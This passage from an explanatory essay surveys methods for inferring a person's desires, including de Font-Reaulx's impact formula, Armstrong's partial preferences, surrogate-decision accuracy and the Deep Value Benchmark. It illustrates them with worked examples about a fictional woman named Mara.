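$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i).$$

In the simple version of the formula, the impact of $o$ on another outcome $x$ comes to

$$\text{Impact}(o,x)=\big[V(x)-V(\neg x)\big]\,\big[P(x\mid o)-P(x\mid \neg o)\big],$$

where $\neg$ means "not" and the probabilities are the person's own. The paper's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated against flu. Suppose that avoiding flu is worth 20 to her and that she thinks the vaccine raises her chance of avoiding it from 60 to 90 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth 20 × 0.3 = 6 to her. If she thought she was already immune, it would be worth nothing.

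De Font-Reaulx thinks researchers have missed this kind of inference because a utility function records how much somebody values an outcome but not why. An algorithm that observes Miriam at the clinic may infer that she enjoys being vaccinated, and then it cannot infer that she would also wash her hands. A similar complaint applies to observers who mistake Mara's love of the Studio for a love of work.

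The method works even for desires about the past. Suppose Mara has lost touch with her brother, and an observer has learned from what she gives up to find him that a reconciliation is worth 30 to her. She thinks that they would have a 60 per cent chance of reconciling if their father had forgiven her, because he would have told her brother, and a 20 per cent chance if he had not. The observer can then infer, without seeing her choose between being forgiven and not being forgiven, that her father's forgiveness is worth 30 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 12 to her as a means to reconciliation.

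These probabilities have to be causal rather than evidential, so de Font-Reaulx says a full version of the formula should replace the simple conditional probabilities with the probabilities of what would happen if somebody brought the outcome about. In Jeffrey's ranking, the photograph that Mara's father may have kept gained value from his forgiveness. Under the full version, it gains no value from it, because keeping the photograph did not cause him to forgive her.

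The formula takes $r(o)$ as given, so it can't help an observer work out what $r(o)$ is. If Mara wants to have been forgiven only because of her brother, the total is 12. If forgiveness is also worth 100 to her for its own sake, the total is 112, and the observer can't learn which is right from facts about her brother. With scorpions, we can supply $r(o)$ because almost everyone wants to avoid pain. It is much harder to infer from human nature how much someone wants to have been forgiven by one particular man, or wants a village they once saw from a bus to survive.

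The observer also needs to know what the person believes, and those beliefs may be false. If Mara's brother has never cared what their father thought, their father's forgiveness would not have brought her any closer to a reconciliation. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a machine should serve the desires people have or the ones they would have if their beliefs were accurate.

### Looking for preferences in a person's thoughts

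Stuart Armstrong, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem with Mindermann, has proposed getting around it by looking for a person's preferences in her mental models, the pictures of the world that she thinks with. The basic units, which he calls partial preferences, each compare two situations that differ in only one respect. Wishing to be rich instead of poor is one example, and Mara's thought that it would be worse if her father had died angry with her would be another.

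Such a thought is about the past, and she can have it even if she could never act on it. If an observer could read it directly, the limits on what choices reveal would not apply. But Armstrong acknowledges that treating these thoughts as her preferences is a normative assumption. Someone could object that her thought about her father expresses grief or guilt rather than a desire.

In practice an observer would have to ask people questions, and asking can change their answers. Armstrong therefore suggests short hypothetical questions that do not put people in an unusual state of mind. He would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where ordinary concepts may no longer apply. A computer would then group similar partial preferences, extend each group to cover every possible situation, and add them up, weighted by strength. People's views about their own preferences, such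 as a wish to be more generous, would affect the weights.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the philosophy of AI, doubts that a computer could extend a person's preferences to unfamiliar cases. He values the existence of good conscious experiences, but he cannot tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Extending his preference to all possible systems would require solving a very hard philosophical problem, and he does not see how standard machine learning could do that. He suggests that people extend their concepts by doing philosophy, and that researchers may first need to understand how they do it.

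Armstrong replied that this difficulty belongs to an earlier stage, when we work out what a person's concepts refer to, and he agreed that standard machine learning cannot yet solve it. The problem is no easier at that stage. Mara's wish for the village to survive raises it too, because she may never have considered whether the village would still count as surviving if its houses became holiday homes, or if everyone moved together to a new site up the valley. An observer who extends her wish to these cases is partly deciding what she wants. Armstrong accepts something like this, and speaks of constructing a person's utility function rather than discovering it.

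### Predicting the wishes of people who cannot answer

Doctors often ask a relative which treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz and two colleagues pooled 16 studies that put the same hypothetical cases to patients and to the people who would decide for them. The relatives and other representatives predicted the patients' answers correctly 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed treatment preferences with them beforehand.

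An accuracy figure like this means little without a baseline. If 70 out of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator, a rule that always predicts refusal is right 70 per cent of the time, although it uses no information about any individual. Relatives who are right 68 per cent of the time may still be more useful if they can recognise some of the 30 patients who would accept.

De Font-Reaulx mentions a proposal by Brian Earp and colleagues for a personalised preference predictor, a computer model that would learn from material the patient has produced, such as emails and messages, and from what other people want. An executor could use something similar for Mara. If she wrote about her father in her letters, the model could use her own statements. If she didn't, its prediction would be based on what people with similar lives want, and would work like the prior that links hard work to caring about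 distant villages.

Researchers can check these predictions only against what people say while they can still speak. A model that passed every such test would be good at predicting Mara's answers to hypothetical questions. But a more accurate model would not settle the economists' dispute about whether those answers express what she wants.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models infer a person's values or superficial preferences from past choices. In the examples a model saw, a value and a superficial feature went together. For example, a user might always choose an assistant that avoided harm and wrote formally over one that was fair and wrote informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoided harm but wrote informally or one that was fair but wrote formally.

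Across more than 100,000 such predictions, nine models followed the value in only 30 per cent of cases and the superficial feature in the rest. The number of examples made almost no difference. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to 33 per cent, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones.

| Value the user had favoured | Predictions that followed the value |
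|---|---|
| Tradition | 51 per cent |
| Universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | 42 per cent |
| All values together | 30 per cent |

The models could tell which option expressed which value when the researchers named the values, so they seem to have had trouble recognising that a value explained the choices. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the percentages may well be out of date.

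The examples in this design fit both explanations perfectly, so they do not show which one is true of the user, and better models would not remove this limitation. A prediction therefore reveals what the model assumes about people, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to go by the value. Suppose every charity Mara supported taught children and also performed old music. After her death, her executor must choose between a charity that only teaches children and one that only performs old music. A model's guess may be sensible, but her donations do not support it over the alternative.

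### Reactions to news

Feelings can be evidence of a desire even when there is nothing to choose. If a solicitor finds a letter in which Mara's father forgives her and she weeps with relief, her reaction is evidence that she cared about his forgiveness. We can model this simply by assuming that the strength of her reaction is proportional to how much the news changes the value she expects. If forgiveness is worth $W$ to her and she thought it had probability $p$, learning that he forgave her raises that value by $W(1-p)$, and learning that he didn't lowers it by $Wp$.

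| What she wants and expects | Reaction to good news | Reaction to bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Forgiveness worth 100, 50 per cent likely | +50 | −50 |
| Forgiveness worth 500, 90 per cent likely | +50 | −450 |
| Forgiveness worth 104.2, 60 per cent likely | +41.7 | −62.5 |
| Forgiveness worth 0 | 0 | 0 |

One reaction isn't enough to determine $W$ and $p$, because the women in the first two rows are equally relieved by good news. The reactions to good and bad news together would be enough, since the distance between them is $W$ and the share of that distance below zero is $p$. They would even distinguish the first and third rows, the two descriptions of Mara that, by Bolker's theorem, give the same ranking of every proposition. So if the strength of feelings can be measured, feelings contain information that a complete ranking lacks.

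They contain it only if the assumption about proportion is right. People often respond more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count this tendency, called loss aversion, among the systematic ways in which people depart from optimal choice. A woman who thought forgiveness 50 per cent likely but felt bad news one and a half times as strongly as good news would react just like the woman in the third row. The observer has to know how her feelings work to draw conclusions from them, just as an observer of choices has to know how she plans. Mara will also only ever get one of the two pieces of news, so the observer has to ask her to imagine the other.

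She may get no news of whether her other desires are fulfilled. An observer can at most watch how she reacts to a promise that the orchestra will play her quartet, or to a report that the observer brings her from the village.

Feelings also depend on what people believe, so they are poor evidence of whether someone cares about a fact or about believing it. If all Mara wants is to be confident that her father forgave her, and each degree of confidence is worth the same to her, the letter will relieve her exactly as much as if she wanted the forgiveness itself. A forged letter would relieve her just as much if she believed it. Feelings can also arise without belief, as when people cry at films they know are fictional.

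Mara's reaction to learning that she was wrong may be more informative. Suppose she was certain for ten years that her father had forgiven her, and then finds a letter, hidden by her sister, that shows he never did. If she wanted only to believe that he had forgiven her, she had what she wanted for ten years, and she has reason to be grateful to her sister and sorry that she found the letter. If she wanted him to have forgiven her, she never had what she wanted, and those years may now seem to her to have rested on a mistake. Anger at her sister would point to the second desire, unless Mara simply hates being lied to.
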